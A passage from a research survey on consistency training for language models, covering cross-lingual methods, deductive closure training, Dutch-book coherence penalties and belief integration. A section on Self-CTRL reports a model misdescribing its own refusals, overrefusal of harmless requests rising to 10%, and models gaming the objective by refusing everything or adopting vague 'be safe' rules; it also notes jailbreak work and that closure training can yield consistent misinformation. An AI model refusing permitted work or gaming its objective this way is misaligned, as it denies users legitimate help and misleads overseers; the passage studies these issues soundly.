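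Minimising the objective directly would require fresh samples from the model throughout training. DCO avoids this by fitting the model's scores for candidate answers to ln p₀(y) + β ln r(y). It needs the questions and candidate answers in both languages, but not the correct answers. As in BCT, the frozen target helps prevent the model from giving the same answer to every question.

### Two worked cases

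Suppose a question has two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and the strengths are equal. The table gives the probability of the right answer before training and at the optimum.

| English before | Swahili before | Product for right answer | Product for wrong answer | Both languages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.28 / 0.46 ≈ 61% |
| 70% | 10% | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.07 / 0.34 ≈ 21% |

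In the first case, the model is more confident in its right answer in English than in its answer in Swahili, so training makes it favour the right answer in both languages. In the second, it is more confident in its wrong answer in Swahili, so training that works as designed makes it favour the wrong answer in both, even though it used to favour the right one in English.

Multiplying the two languages' probabilities treats them as independent evidence. If the model gives an answer 70% probability in each language, the optimum gives it 84%. But the same parameters produce both distributions, and the model may have learned the same error in both languages from related training text. Agreement between the languages is therefore weaker evidence than the calculation assumes.

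### Choosing which language should move

DCO has a separate strength for each language, which sets how much the other language influences its answers. The strength for English, for example, sets how much Swahili influences the English answers. Liu, Qi and colleagues keep the product of the two strengths at 1, which ensures that the optimal distributions differ only in sharpness. A developer can anchor on one language, so that its answers change little, by giving it the smaller strength.

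This is the effect on the second case, where the right answer began at 70% in English and 10% in Swahili:

| Setting | English strength | Swahili strength | English after | Swahili after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 21% | 21% |
| Anchored on English | 0.1 | 10 | 65% | 99.8% |
| Anchored on Swahili | 10 | 0.1 | Almost 0% | 11% |

Both languages rank the answers the same way in every row, so RankC would be 100 in all three.

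Anchoring on English works for this question, but the setting applies to every question. If the right answer had started at 30% in English and 90% in Swahili, anchoring on English would have cut it to 0.2% in Swahili. The model would lose facts this way if it knew them only in Swahili.

Liu, Qi and colleagues tried the three settings on MMMLU, pairing English with Swahili and then with Yoruba.

| Pair and setting | RankC before | RankC after | Change in English accuracy | Change in other language's accuracy |
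|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili, equal | 49.37 | 59.21 | −4.80 | +2.29 |
| Swahili, anchored on Swahili | 49.37 | 59.50 | −11.74 | +0.18 |
| Swahili, anchored on English | 49.37 | 56.59 | Slight rise | +4.24 |
| Yoruba, equal | 45.67 | 57.16 | −15.94 | −1.18 |
| Yoruba, anchored on Yoruba | 45.67 | 55.40 | −19.97 | −1.22 |
| Yoruba, anchored on English | 45.67 | 51.66 | +2.98 | +1.43 |

Consistency rose in every setting, but for each language pair it rose least in the only setting that preserved English performance. Choosing the setting by RankC alone would have lowered English performance by almost 12 points with Swahili and 16 with Yoruba. With equal strengths, English performance fell when paired with Yoruba, and Yoruba did not improve.

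Anchoring affected which answers the model changed. When the training anchored on English, the model changed its answers to 19% of the English questions and 54% of the Swahili ones. When it anchored on Swahili, the model changed 34% and 45%, respectively.

The paper's advice is to anchor on the language in which the model is better, or to choose the strengths with a small validation set. Both approaches require evidence about which language is more reliable. DCO doesn't need correct answers for its training questions, but it isn't safe to run without any check on accuracy.

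### Results with stronger languages

The main experiments covered 26 languages and nine models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In one experiment, Liu, Qi and colleagues trained each model on 12 languages at once, leaving out Swahili and Yoruba. They compared DCO with supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, with DPO, which here trained the model to prefer a correct answer over a wrong one, and with CALM, which uses a vote across languages. The table gives their average MMMLU results for five models.

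| Training | Uses correct answers? | RankC | English accuracy | Accuracy in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | – | 70.3 | 67.3% | 57.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Yes | +1.8 | +1.9 | +3.0 |
| DPO | Yes | +6.6 | +4.6 | +6.6 |
| DPO, then DCO | Yes | +8.9 | +4.3 | +6.4 |
| CALM | No | +2.4 | −1.4 | −0.8 |
| DCO | No | +6.9 | +2.7 | +4.3 |

DCO raised consistency about as much as DPO without using any correct answers, but it raised accuracy less. Adding DCO after DPO raised consistency further and left accuracy almost unchanged.

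The gains were largest on BMLAMA, a set of factual statements that a model completes from a list of names or other words. Training five models on English and one other language at a time raised average accuracy in the other languages by 12 to 18 points and also improved accuracy in English. Liu, Qi and colleagues suggest that names are easier to align across languages than option letters. Training Qwen2.5-14B on Korean and French, without English, also raised accuracy, from 41% to 52% in Korean and from 37% to 54% in French.

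According to the paper, training without correct answers can improve accuracy because a model tends to be less certain when it is wrong. On MMMLU, the entropy of Qwen2.5-14B's answer distributions averaged 0.41 when it was right and 0.98 when it was wrong. When distributions from different languages are multiplied together, a nearly flat one has little effect on the result. In the two-answer example, a 50–50 split in one language would leave the other language's probabilities unchanged. Languages in which the model is less certain therefore have less influence.

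If training reached the optimum exactly, Qwen2.5-14B would answer 77.0% of the MMMLU questions correctly, compared with 72.5% for the original model in English. This supports the explanation, but only on average. Entropy varied widely in both groups, with standard deviations of 0.41 and 0.33, so some wrong answers were as confident as right ones. The average pattern seems to fail for Swahili and Yoruba. If the model's distributions in those languages had been flat, equal strengths would not have changed its accuracy in English. That accuracy fell, which suggests that many of the model's errors in Swahili and Yoruba were confident.

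In nearly all these tests, the model ranked a list of given answers. Liu, Qi and colleagues also ran a small trial, which they describe as a feasibility check, with freely written solutions in English and Chinese. It used reinforcement learning on the original objective, and Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems rose from 89.2% to 90.0% in English and from 83.6% to 86.8% in Chinese.

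### Transfer to other subjects and formats

To test whether the training affects more than the facts it covers, Liu, Qi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B only on 390 MMMLU questions about high school microeconomics. RankC rose by 10 to 11 points in anatomy, medical genetics, high school mathematics and college mathematics. Average accuracy outside English also rose by 12 points in college mathematics. A few hundred economics questions can't have taught the model this much mathematics, so the training must have made existing ability easier to use in other languages.

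In high school world history, however, RankC rose by only about 3 points, and average accuracy outside English did not improve. The model already scored above 80 in eight of the 14 languages, which left less room for improvement, but that can't be the whole reason. Hindi and Bengali started at about 74 and gained only 3 to 5 points, while languages with similar starting scores in medical genetics gained 8 points or more.

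Changing the answer format limited transfer much more. Qi and colleagues, three of whom also worked on DCO, found that DCO training on BMLAMA had almost no effect on MMMLU, where the answers are letters. Training on XCSQA, a multiple-choice commonsense dataset, raised RankC on MMMLU by 4 to 7 points, but training on MMMLU itself raised it more. They conclude that the large gains mainly reflect better alignment near the training task.

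The microeconomics result therefore seems less likely to show that the model's knowledge became connected across languages in general. The test questions covered new subjects, but the model still had to choose among the same four answer letters.

### Taking a vote across languages

A simpler approach is to treat English as the standard and train the model's answers in other languages to match its English ones. Qi and colleagues found this unreliable. Training Qwen2.5-7B this way on English and one other language at a time raised RankC by 17.7 points on BMLAMA, but on MMMLU it lowered RankC by 7.9 points and accuracy by 11.3. The approach also prevents the model from learning from a correct answer in another language when its English answer is wrong.

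*CALM* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the model towards its own most common answer across all languages. The model first answers each question several times in each language, with written reasoning. A program then translates a response that gives the most common answer into the language of each response that gives a different one, and DPO trains the model to prefer the response with the most common answer.

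With Llama 3 8B, accuracy on XCSQA rose from 73.1% to 74.1% in English and from 52.1% to 57.6% in Chinese. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it rose by about 3 points in each language. The winning answers were often wrong, but training on only the correct ones did not improve on CALM's results for Llama 3. Wang, Fan and colleagues suggest that even a wrong winning answer may reflect a better understanding of the question. Another possibility is that discarding the wrong winners left too little training data.

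Their experiments used two to six languages, mostly ones with plenty of training text. Qi and colleagues used a broader selection of languages and found that the winning answer was correct only 39% to 60% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. CALM's gains were correspondingly small.

A majority vote ignores how strongly the model prefers an answer in each language, while DCO takes this into account. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model gives the right one a probability of 90% in English but 45% in each of two other languages. If each language counts as one vote, the wrong answer wins by two to one. Multiplying the probabilities across languages and normalizing gives the right answer about 86%, because the model only slightly prefers the wrong answer in the other two languages. This advantage disappears when the model is confident in the wrong answer in the weaker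 languages.

### Rewarding agreement in reasoning

Voting may work better on mathematical problems because they have many more possible wrong answers, so mistaken solutions often reach different numbers while correct ones must agree.

Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, trained models on 1,000 English problems from GSM8K without the answers. The model translates each problem itself, then writes 32 solutions in each language. The reward for a solution with final answer y is

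R = ln q(y)

where q(y) is the share of solutions in a comparison group that reach the same answer. If 60% of them reach 18 and 10% reach 20, a solution ending in 18 gets about −0.51 and one ending in 20 gets about −2.30. The reasoning itself receives no score, so it can differ between languages.

The three comparison groups were solutions in the same language, solutions in English, and solutions in all languages together. The table shows the improvement in average accuracy on MGSM, a translated set of school mathematics problems.

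| Comparison group | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same language | +5.6 | +4.6 |
| English | +7.3 | +16.8 |
| All languages | +7.8 | +15.4 |

The training in the first row is a control, because it rewards the model for repeating itself without comparing languages. This training accounts for most of the improvement in the smaller model but less than a third of it in the larger one. English was the best target for the 7B model, which was much stronger in English than in any other language.

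With all languages as the target, the 14B model's average accuracy rose from 55.2% to 76.9%. Training the 7B model on Bengali alone raised its accuracy in the other languages by an average of 15.6 points. On three other reasoning benchmarks, the 14B model gained 3 to 6 points. This transfer is broader than DCO showed between answer formats, though all three benchmarks still test reasoning.

Accuracy in the weakest languages did not always improve. In the main experiment, the 7B model's Swahili accuracy fell from 19.8% to 17.6%, although the 14B model's rose from 40.4% to 49.6%. Some of the gains in stronger languages may have little to do with mathematical ability. Before training, the 7B model scored 40% in Spanish and 55% in Thai, which would be unlikely if it could express its ability equally well in both. The training may have taught it to present its solutions properly in Spanish.

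### When the answers should differ

"Should I leave a tip after dining at a restaurant?" usually calls for a yes in English and a no in Japanese. The language of the question is evidence about where the user is, so a model that takes it into account isn't making a mistake. Liu, Qi and colleagues warn that strict consistency training could erase such legitimate differences and ask researchers to separate them from undesirable inconsistency. CALM is meant only for questions whose answers don't depend on culture.

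Consistency training might affect answers to cultural questions even if developers exclude those questions from the training. Qi and colleagues tested this with GeoMLAMA, which contains questions about local customs and geography. In a subset where the correct answers differ between English and either Chinese or Persian, DCO changed accuracy by less than 2 points in every language. The subset contained only 100 questions for Chinese and 60 for Persian, so small losses would be hard to detect.

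Another test used BLEnD, a set of questions about everyday life, without naming the country or listing possible answers. Most changes in accuracy were small, but one Gemma 3 model lost 4.3 points in languages other than English. Questions without answer options may reveal losses that multiple-choice tests miss.

*Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) reports that earlier alignment methods consistently helped models use general knowledge across languages but made their answers less suited to the local culture. Adjusting the activations at certain layers brought back some of the lost answers, so the training had suppressed part of the local knowledge without removing it. Some of the loss, however, appeared permanent.

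Naming the country can remove the conflict. "Should I leave a tip at a restaurant in Japan?" has the same answer in every language, and a model that knows it only in Japanese ought to be able to use it in English. *Cross-Lingual Consensus* (2026) describes an attempt to share cultural knowledge this way, using agreement between languages to select training answers. Performance in English improved by an average of 5% across 16 regions. But it fell in Hausa, Assamese and Sundanese, whose speakers know some of those regions' cultures best. Each of these languages had very little training data.

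## Agreement between logically related answers

A model can answer a question the same way in every wording and translation and still fail to draw conclusions from that answer. It may accept statement P and accept that P implies Q, yet deny Q. Training on equivalent questions can't correct this, because it only compares versions of the same statement, and P and Q are different statements.

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) describes a test for such failures. It checks whether a model that accepts both A and "A implies B" also accepts B. Only cases where the model accepts both premises count, so that ignorance of either isn't mistaken for a lapse in logic. Larger Claude and Mistral models tended to be somewhat more coherent, but the best model in the test, Claude 1.2, was an exception.

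### Coherence, completeness and deductive closure

*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as coherent if the statements it assigns high probability to are logically compatible. A model is complete if, whenever it assigns high probability to a statement, it also assigns high probability to that statement's consequences. The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them, and a model that is both coherent and complete is closed under deduction.

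In this chain, each statement implies the next:

1. Charlie Chaplin was born in 1889 and died in 1977.
2. Chaplin died at the age of 87 or 88.
3. Chaplin never turned 90.

| What the model accepts | Coherent? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 only | Yes | No |
| Statements 1 and 2, and that Chaplin turned 90 | No | No |
| All three statements | Yes | Yes |
| That Chaplin was born in 1879, died in 1977 at 97 or 98, and so turned 90 | Yes | Yes |

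Every statement in the last row is false, so closure doesn't guarantee truth. The first row shows a common failure. A model that can't say how old Chaplin was when he died may answer correctly once the prompt gives the years of his birth and death. It can make the inference when the prompt contains the premises, but ordinary training raises the probability of the statements in the training text, not necessarily of their consequences.

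Comparing statements two at a time would miss some contradictions. Any two of Lewis's three beliefs about Princeton could be true together, but not all three.

### Deductive closure training

Akyürek and colleagues' method, deductive closure training, uses a model's skill at inference to produce its own training data.

1. Collect some seed statements, either from a trusted source or by asking the model to write them.
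2. Ask the model for statements that each seed implies and statements that contradict it. An optional check asks the model again whether each relation holds, and discards the doubtful ones.
3. Ask the model how likely each statement is to be true. Then choose the most probable set of true and false labels that respects all the implications and contradictions.
4. Fine-tune the model on the statements labelled true. For fact-checking, statements labelled false can also serve as examples, with "false" as the correct verdict.

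In the general objective, this replaces "the answers must be the same" with "the answers must respect the logical relation between the statements".

One of the paper's seeds is the false statement that country music originated in the United Kingdom. From it, the model infers that the UK is famous for country music. Suppose it also writes a contradicting statement, that country music originated in the United States, and gives the three statements probabilities of 60%, 20% and 90% (these numbers are invented). If the seed is true, the implication must be true and the contradiction false, which has a score of

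0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012

If the seed is false, it places no restriction on the other two, and the best labels score

0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288

The method therefore labels the seed false, even though the model considered it more likely true than false when judging it alone.

This correction works only if the model's related beliefs are more accurate than its belief about the seed. If the model gave the implication 70% and the contradiction 20%, labelling the seed true would score 0.336 and labelling it false would score at most 0.224. Fine-tuning would then strengthen the error and the beliefs that follow from it.

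A false seed does more damage when it comes from a source the developer trusts, because the program fixes its label as true and discards whatever conflicts with it. In the paper's example, the model would then learn that country music and the steam train were invented in the same country. Someone checking the original claim against related answers would find that they all agreed. Akyürek and colleagues warn that people could use the method to produce logically consistent misinformation.

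Akyürek and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the method, without the selection step, can make a model more accurate by training it on its own text if two conditions hold. The first is that enough of the seeds that lead to a given question are correct, say at least 80%. The second is that a correct seed in the prompt multiplies the probability of a right answer, on average, by at least 1/0.8 = 1.25, for example from 40% to 50%. After training, the correct seeds alone would then contribute 0.8 × 50% = 40%, which matches the original accuracy, and any right answers that follow from incorrect seeds are a gain.

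### What closure training achieved

The experiments used Llama 2 7B, a small, older model. The first test was CREAK, in which the model labels claims true or false.

| Training | Labelled claims supplied for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None, with four examples in the prompt | 0 | 71.7% |
| The model's own seeds only | 0 | 80.0% |
| Seeds, implications and contradictions, without selection | 0 | 77.5% |
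| Full method | 0 | 83.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20 | 77.2% |
| Full method | 20 | 80.6% |

Adding implications and contradictions helped only when the method also selected a consistent set. But the results varied by several points between runs, so the advantage of the full method over seeds alone is uncertain.

Akyürek and colleagues also tested coherence on 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as that Zendaya was raised in the US and that she was raised in Scotland. The full method reduced how often the model called both claims true, from 34.4% of pairs to 19.2%. Training on seeds alone reduced it to 20.4%, so the logical steps added little.

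Some of the improvement came from the model calling more claims false. The reported figures imply that it called both claims false in about 28% of pairs with the full method, up from about 18%. With contradictions but no implications, it called both claims true in only 12.0% of pairs, but both false in about 37%. One of the two false verdicts on such a pair is a mistake, even though they don't contradict each other.

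### Spreading a new fact

Fact updates are a sharper test because researchers know exactly what has changed. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) edited a version of BERT that judged claims true or false. Fine-tuning the first layer always changed the verdict on the chosen claim, but only 42% of the verdicts on its paraphrases. Fine-tuning every layer changed 96% of the verdicts on paraphrases, but also 13% of the verdicts on other claims.

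Their own method, KnowledgeEditor, trains a second network to choose the parameter changes. It changed 83% of the verdicts on paraphrases, or 95% when the second network was also trained on paraphrases, and left about 98% of other verdicts unchanged. Paraphrases were less of a problem in question answering, where fine-tuning one layer was enough for the model to give the new answer to about 90% of them.

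Implications proved much harder. A model that learns of a new prime minister should also change its answer about the prime minister's spouse. MQuAKE tests this with questions that combine a new fact with other knowledge. The new facts are deliberately false, so the model can't already know them. Akyürek and colleagues compared closure training with ordinary fine-tuning, with MEMIT, which edits parameters directly, and with MeLLo, which keeps the new facts in an external memory.

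| Method | Accuracy with 10 new facts | 100 new facts | 1,000 new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the facts | 0.7% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| MEMIT | 11.1% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| MeLLo | 15.3% | 12.1% | 11.4% |
| Closure training | 30.0% | 18.9% | 15.4% |

For the closure training in this table, the model also wrote down background knowledge and combined it with the new fact. Training on only these combined inferences gave the best result for ten facts, 41.7%, but the updated model still missed most of the consequences.

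Many of the inferences were also invalid. Akyürek and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that only about a third were strict implications, though most were plausible. When told that the basketball player Chauncey Billups was associated with pesäpallo, a sport popular in Finland, the model inferred that he was born there. Training on such guesses links a new fact to more claims, including some that don't follow from it.

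The model often failed to reverse even simple statements. After ordinary fine-tuning on statements such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence", it correctly answered reversed questions such as "Who is Karen Lawrence's child?" only 2.2% of the time. Closure training raised this to 48.3%. For statements linking people to descriptions, accuracy in the untrained direction rose only from about 3% to 11–16%.

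The model had written reversed versions of only 22% of the parent statements, so it learned some reversals that the method had not spelled out. Writing out a consequence was not always enough, however, since the model had reversed 43% of the statements that began with a description but scored just 15.7% on the reverse questions.

Facts seem to be more stable when a model also answers related questions correctly. Xu and colleagues scored each fact by multiplying a model's accuracy on the main question by the geometric mean of its accuracy on neighbouring questions, such as those about prerequisites and implications. They then compared the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring 35% of the facts that the model had always answered correctly when asked directly. Under pressure from simulated peers, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6% on the high-scoring facts and by 28.8% on the low-scoring ones, and three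 other models showed the same pattern. However, the score is higher when neighbouring answers are correct, so it can't separate the benefit of a connected belief from that of knowing more about the subject.

### Probabilities and Dutch books

Sorting statements into accepted and rejected loses information about confidence. If a model gives P a probability of 90% and "P implies Q" a probability of 90%, it can coherently give Q as little as 80%. This uncertainty can add up over a long chain of inferences, so a model can coherently give each step a high probability and the conclusion a much lower one.

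A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example of a model whose forecasts of a stock's next-day return were incoherent. The model gave a 40.00% probability to a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 38.33% to one between 0 and 1, and 81.67% to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 78.33%.

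These answers are inconsistent because a bettor could make a guaranteed profit if each probability were the price of a ticket that pays $1 when the event happens. The bettor buys the first two tickets for a total of 78.33 cents and sells the third for 81.67 cents, which leaves 3.34 cents. If the return falls between −1 and 1, one of the bought tickets pays the dollar that the bettor owes on the sold one. Otherwise, no ticket pays. The bettor keeps the 3.34 cents either way.

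Such a guaranteed profit is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no one can make a Dutch book against it. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using the size of the largest one as a training penalty:

L(p) = max over b of [min over ω of Σ bᵢ(eᵢ(ω) − pᵢ)], with Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and bᵢ is the bettor's stake on it, which is negative for a sold ticket. The term eᵢ(ω) is 1 if the event happens in outcome ω and 0 otherwise. The bettor chooses the stakes that maximize profit in the worst outcome. In the example, a stake of one third on each ticket guarantees a profit of 1.11 cents. The guaranteed profit also gives the size of the smallest correction that makes the probabilities add up, which here is to raise the first two by 1.11 percentage points and lower the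 third by the same amount.

A program can calculate the penalty without knowing what happened to the stock. Andrews and Sarkar calculated it for 15 models, asking each question in a separate session. The average profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, though the models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence.

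Irrelevant remarks made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent, especially when a user guessed that the probability was around 70% while admitting that the guess was uninformed. The incoherence almost disappeared when all 14 events were in the same prompt. The model can evidently make its probabilities consistent when it handles them together, but this may only mean that it can do the arithmetic.

Coherence also differs from calibration. In a calibrated model, events given a probability of 70%, for example, happen about 70% of the time. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, shows that neither property guarantees the other. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a model gives "rain" a probability of 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, but always gives "no rain" 50%. The answers to each question are calibrated, but the two probabilities add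 up to 150% or 50%, never 100%. A model can also give perfectly coherent probabilities that are unrelated to the weather, and no test of coherence would reveal this.

### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, argues that ordinary training on text can create Dutch books. Suppose half the training text comes from writers who assert a claim and half from writers who deny it, and the two groups write in different styles. A model that predicts this text perfectly might give the claim 70% in one style and 30% in the other. Each probability is a good prediction of what the writer would say, but a user's choice of style is not evidence about whether the claim is true. A bettor could buy a ticket on the claim for 30 cents in one style and sell it for 70 cents in the other. More text of the same kind would not remove the difference.

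To remove it, Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on factual questions with a penalty for two kinds of guaranteed profit:

negation: |p(A) + p(not A) − 1| / 2

format: |p₁(A) − p₂(A)| / 2

The formats were a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. The penalty nearly eliminated the negation profit, but two of the four runs collapsed. Dragonevskiy found that a collapsed model either gave everything a probability of 50% or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but not with the facts.

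A second experiment added an accuracy term, (p − t)², where t is 1 for a statement known to be true and 0 for one known to be false. This prevented most of the collapses.

| Training | Negation profit (median) | Format profit (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Factual questions | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Factual questions and accuracy term | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Factual questions, accuracy term and betting penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

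The accuracy term explains part of the negation result, because a model that learns that A is true and "not A" is false will give them probabilities that sum to about 1. Only the betting penalty improved agreement between formats. Accuracy on new factual questions was 84.8% with both terms and 83.2% with neither.

The training also made the model more coherent about chains of comparisons, such as A being larger than B and B larger than C, even though the penalty had not covered them. But in the first experiment, the training did not clearly help with statements joined by "and". The larger Qwen2.5-7B had almost no incoherence by the main measure even before training, but it was also nearly certain of most of its answers, right or wrong. Dragonevskiy accepts that false beliefs can be consistent, so a coherent flat-earther would pass every purely logical test.

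### Agreement between self-description and behaviour

A model's description of its own behaviour implies how it will act. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct described itself as refusing requests that involve stereotypes or discrimination, but then complied with a request to argue that non-Western thinkers should be ignored. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to make a model's description and behaviour agree, by changing either one.

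They first tested this with 100 imaginary coins. They fine-tuned a model to produce sequences of flips for each coin, but told it the probability of heads for only half of them. Self-CTRL then rewarded the model for stating a probability that fitted its own flips. If it produced seven heads and three tails, a stated probability of 70% would get a reward of

7 ln 0.7 + 3 ln 0.3 ≈ −6.11

and a stated probability of 30% would get about −9.50. On ten coins left out of this training, the match between the stated probabilities and the model's own flips, measured by R², rose from 0.24 to 0.64. Teaching a model the true probabilities of the other coins directly gave 0.62. The training seems to have given the model a way to report information that it could previously use only for producing flips.

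The second test covered refusals. When the training changed only Llama's descriptions, another model used them to write requests that Llama would refuse, and Llama refused 92% of these, up from 36%. When the training changed only the behaviour, Llama's failure rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%. Its behaviour also only partly came to match its descriptions. Llama refused 62% of the requests that the other model wrote for it to refuse, up from 36%, but the descriptions still did not help that model predict Llama's responses to a separate set of borderline requests.

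A model can also satisfy this objective by refusing everything and describing itself accurately, or by adopting a rule such as "be safe" that fits almost any behaviour. Pres and colleagues found models often drifted toward such vague rules. To counter this, they asked for specific conditions, penalised needless refusals, and had judges with conflicting ethical views decide whether each response followed the rule.

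### Belief consistency in a growing conversation

A model's earlier answers and reasoning become part of the prompt for its later ones, so its belief can change even when it receives no new information. *From Drift to Coherence* reports that a model's probabilities drift when it answers the same question repeatedly, but settle over time. A consistent model must still be able to change its beliefs. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that only some new information should revise a model's belief.

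In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's belief stays consistent as its context grows. They used multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct, so a model's skill at finding the right answer could not affect its score. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Further training on code and mathematical text improved belief consistency, but the same models made more logical errors.

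Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that belief consistency and superficial consistency do not necessarily occur together. A model might keep the same belief but make mistakes in its written reasoning, or its belief might shift while its written reasoning shows no contradictions. A reward based only on contradictions in the text could penalise the first model and miss the shift in the second model's belief.

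## Whether the training unifies knowledge or only smooths answers

Suppose a model used to say that the network behind *Zoey 101* was Nickelodeon when asked in English and MTV when asked in Spanish. After consistency training on multiple-choice questions, it chooses Nickelodeon in both languages. The training may have unified the model's knowledge, or it may have only made its answers agree and left the link to MTV in place. The two explanations predict different behaviour in situations the training did not cover.

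| Situation outside the training | If integrated | If only smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| The same question in Swahili | Nickelodeon | Possibly MTV |
| The Spanish question with no options to choose from | Nickelodeon | Possibly MTV |
| A request in Spanish for another series from the same network | *SpongeBob SquarePants* | Possibly *Beavis and Butt-Head* |
| A task in Spanish to email the network for permission to use a clip | The model emails Nickelodeon | It may email MTV |
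| A researcher alters the internal state behind the English answer | Behaviour changes in all these situations | Behaviour changes in only some of them |

The last column can't be more definite, because smoothing often slightly affects answers outside the training data. One failure doesn't disprove integration either, since the model may be too weak in Swahili to answer. A fair test covers many facts and compares the trained model with the original and with a control that received the same amount of ordinary training.

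### What each test can establish

The easiest test is to reword the questions. *Beyond Compression* (2026) describes a version for mathematics problems that gives a model 16 attempts at each of three rewordings. After pretraining, Qwen3-4B solved 53% of the problems in at least one rewording and 26% in all three. By the end of its later training, it solved 89% and 84%, so if it could solve a problem in one rewording, it could usually solve it in all three. DSMath-7B solved 46% in at least one rewording and 21% in all three before its final stage of training, and 45% and 20% after it. The paper's interpretation is that this stage, which used reinforcement learning, made some existing solutions more probable without making them more robust.

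A model that passes has learned something more general than a set of sentences, but it may have learned only a general habit. For example, the effect of BCT partly carried over to biases not used in training, perhaps because the model had learned to discount whatever surrounds a question.

Free-form recall is harder than multiple choice because the model has to produce the answer rather than recognise it in a list. However, a model can also improve at free-form recall by learning to write its answers in the right language or format, which needn't affect how its knowledge is connected.

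Using a fact in inference is harder still for models, and those that had just learned a new fact mostly failed to draw its implications. Passing such a test is weak evidence of inference if the model could have memorised the implication separately. A test can avoid this problem by putting an invented premise in the prompt. For example, the prompt could say that an archive gives Nickelodeon series blue labels and MTV series red ones, then ask for the colour of the label on *Zoey 101*. The model can't have memorised the answer, and because the prompt names both networks, it doesn't hint at either.

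If a model acts on a belief, the belief guides more than the model's answers to questions. But actions also depend on goals, so the task has to make the goal clear. A model that emails MTV, for example, may have misunderstood the task.

The final test is to edit the model's internal state and see what else changes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give the example of a model that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. A researcher changes the activations that seem to mark "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true so that they mark it as false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation. To show integration, the same edit should also change the model's answers in other languages and on other tasks. Some of these tasks should require a different word as the answer, because an edit close to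 the output may change only the next word.

Weaker internal evidence can't replace such an edit. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* reported that BCT improved a model's answers while moving its activations on clean and wrapped prompts further apart. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) found in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* that bringing internal representations closer together was not enough to make behaviour match.

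Researchers can also train a probe, a small program that reads information from activations, but a successful probe shows only that the information is there. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a grid to find a key and unlock a door. A probe could read from the activations how settled the model was on a move. When the researchers pushed the same activations toward a chosen move, the model made that move in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than after a random push. When they instead added a sentence to its written reasoning recommending its second choice, its preferred move changed in 62.5% to 100% of cases, depending on how confident it had been. The failed edits to the activations don't prove that the model ignores the information the probe read, because other edits might have worked.

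### When smoothing would count as integration

Even perfect results on the behavioural tests would leave a philosophical disagreement about what belief is. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, distinguishes superficial accounts, on which belief is a pattern in what we can observe, from deep accounts, on which it is whatever causes that pattern.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends a superficial account of belief in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous, for example, is to be disposed to call them hideous, refuse to wear them, think less of a friend's taste for buying them, and so on. On this account, full belief also involves conscious experience, so for AI systems he proposes the term "belief\*", which leaves experience out.

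A language model believes\* that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table if it usually says so when asked, relies on it when it is relevant, rarely denies it and draws the obvious conclusions from it. The model must also keep doing so unless it receives contrary evidence. In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed this test when it answered first iron and then cobalt in the same reply.

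Applied to consistency training, the dispositional argument runs as follows.

1. To believe a claim is to have a broad and stable pattern of dispositions to assert it, reason from it and act on it.
2. Any internal mechanism that supports the whole pattern will do.
3. Training that smoothed a model's behaviour widely enough would produce the whole pattern.
4. Such training would therefore give the model one integrated belief, however its parameters stored the information.

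The representational argument reaches the opposite conclusion.

1. To believe a claim is to have an internal representation that marks it as true and guides behaviour.
2. Different internal arrangements can produce the same behaviour. A model might have one record of the fact, a separate record for each language, or an old false record that something else always outweighs.
3. Only a model in which one record serves all these contexts has an integrated belief.
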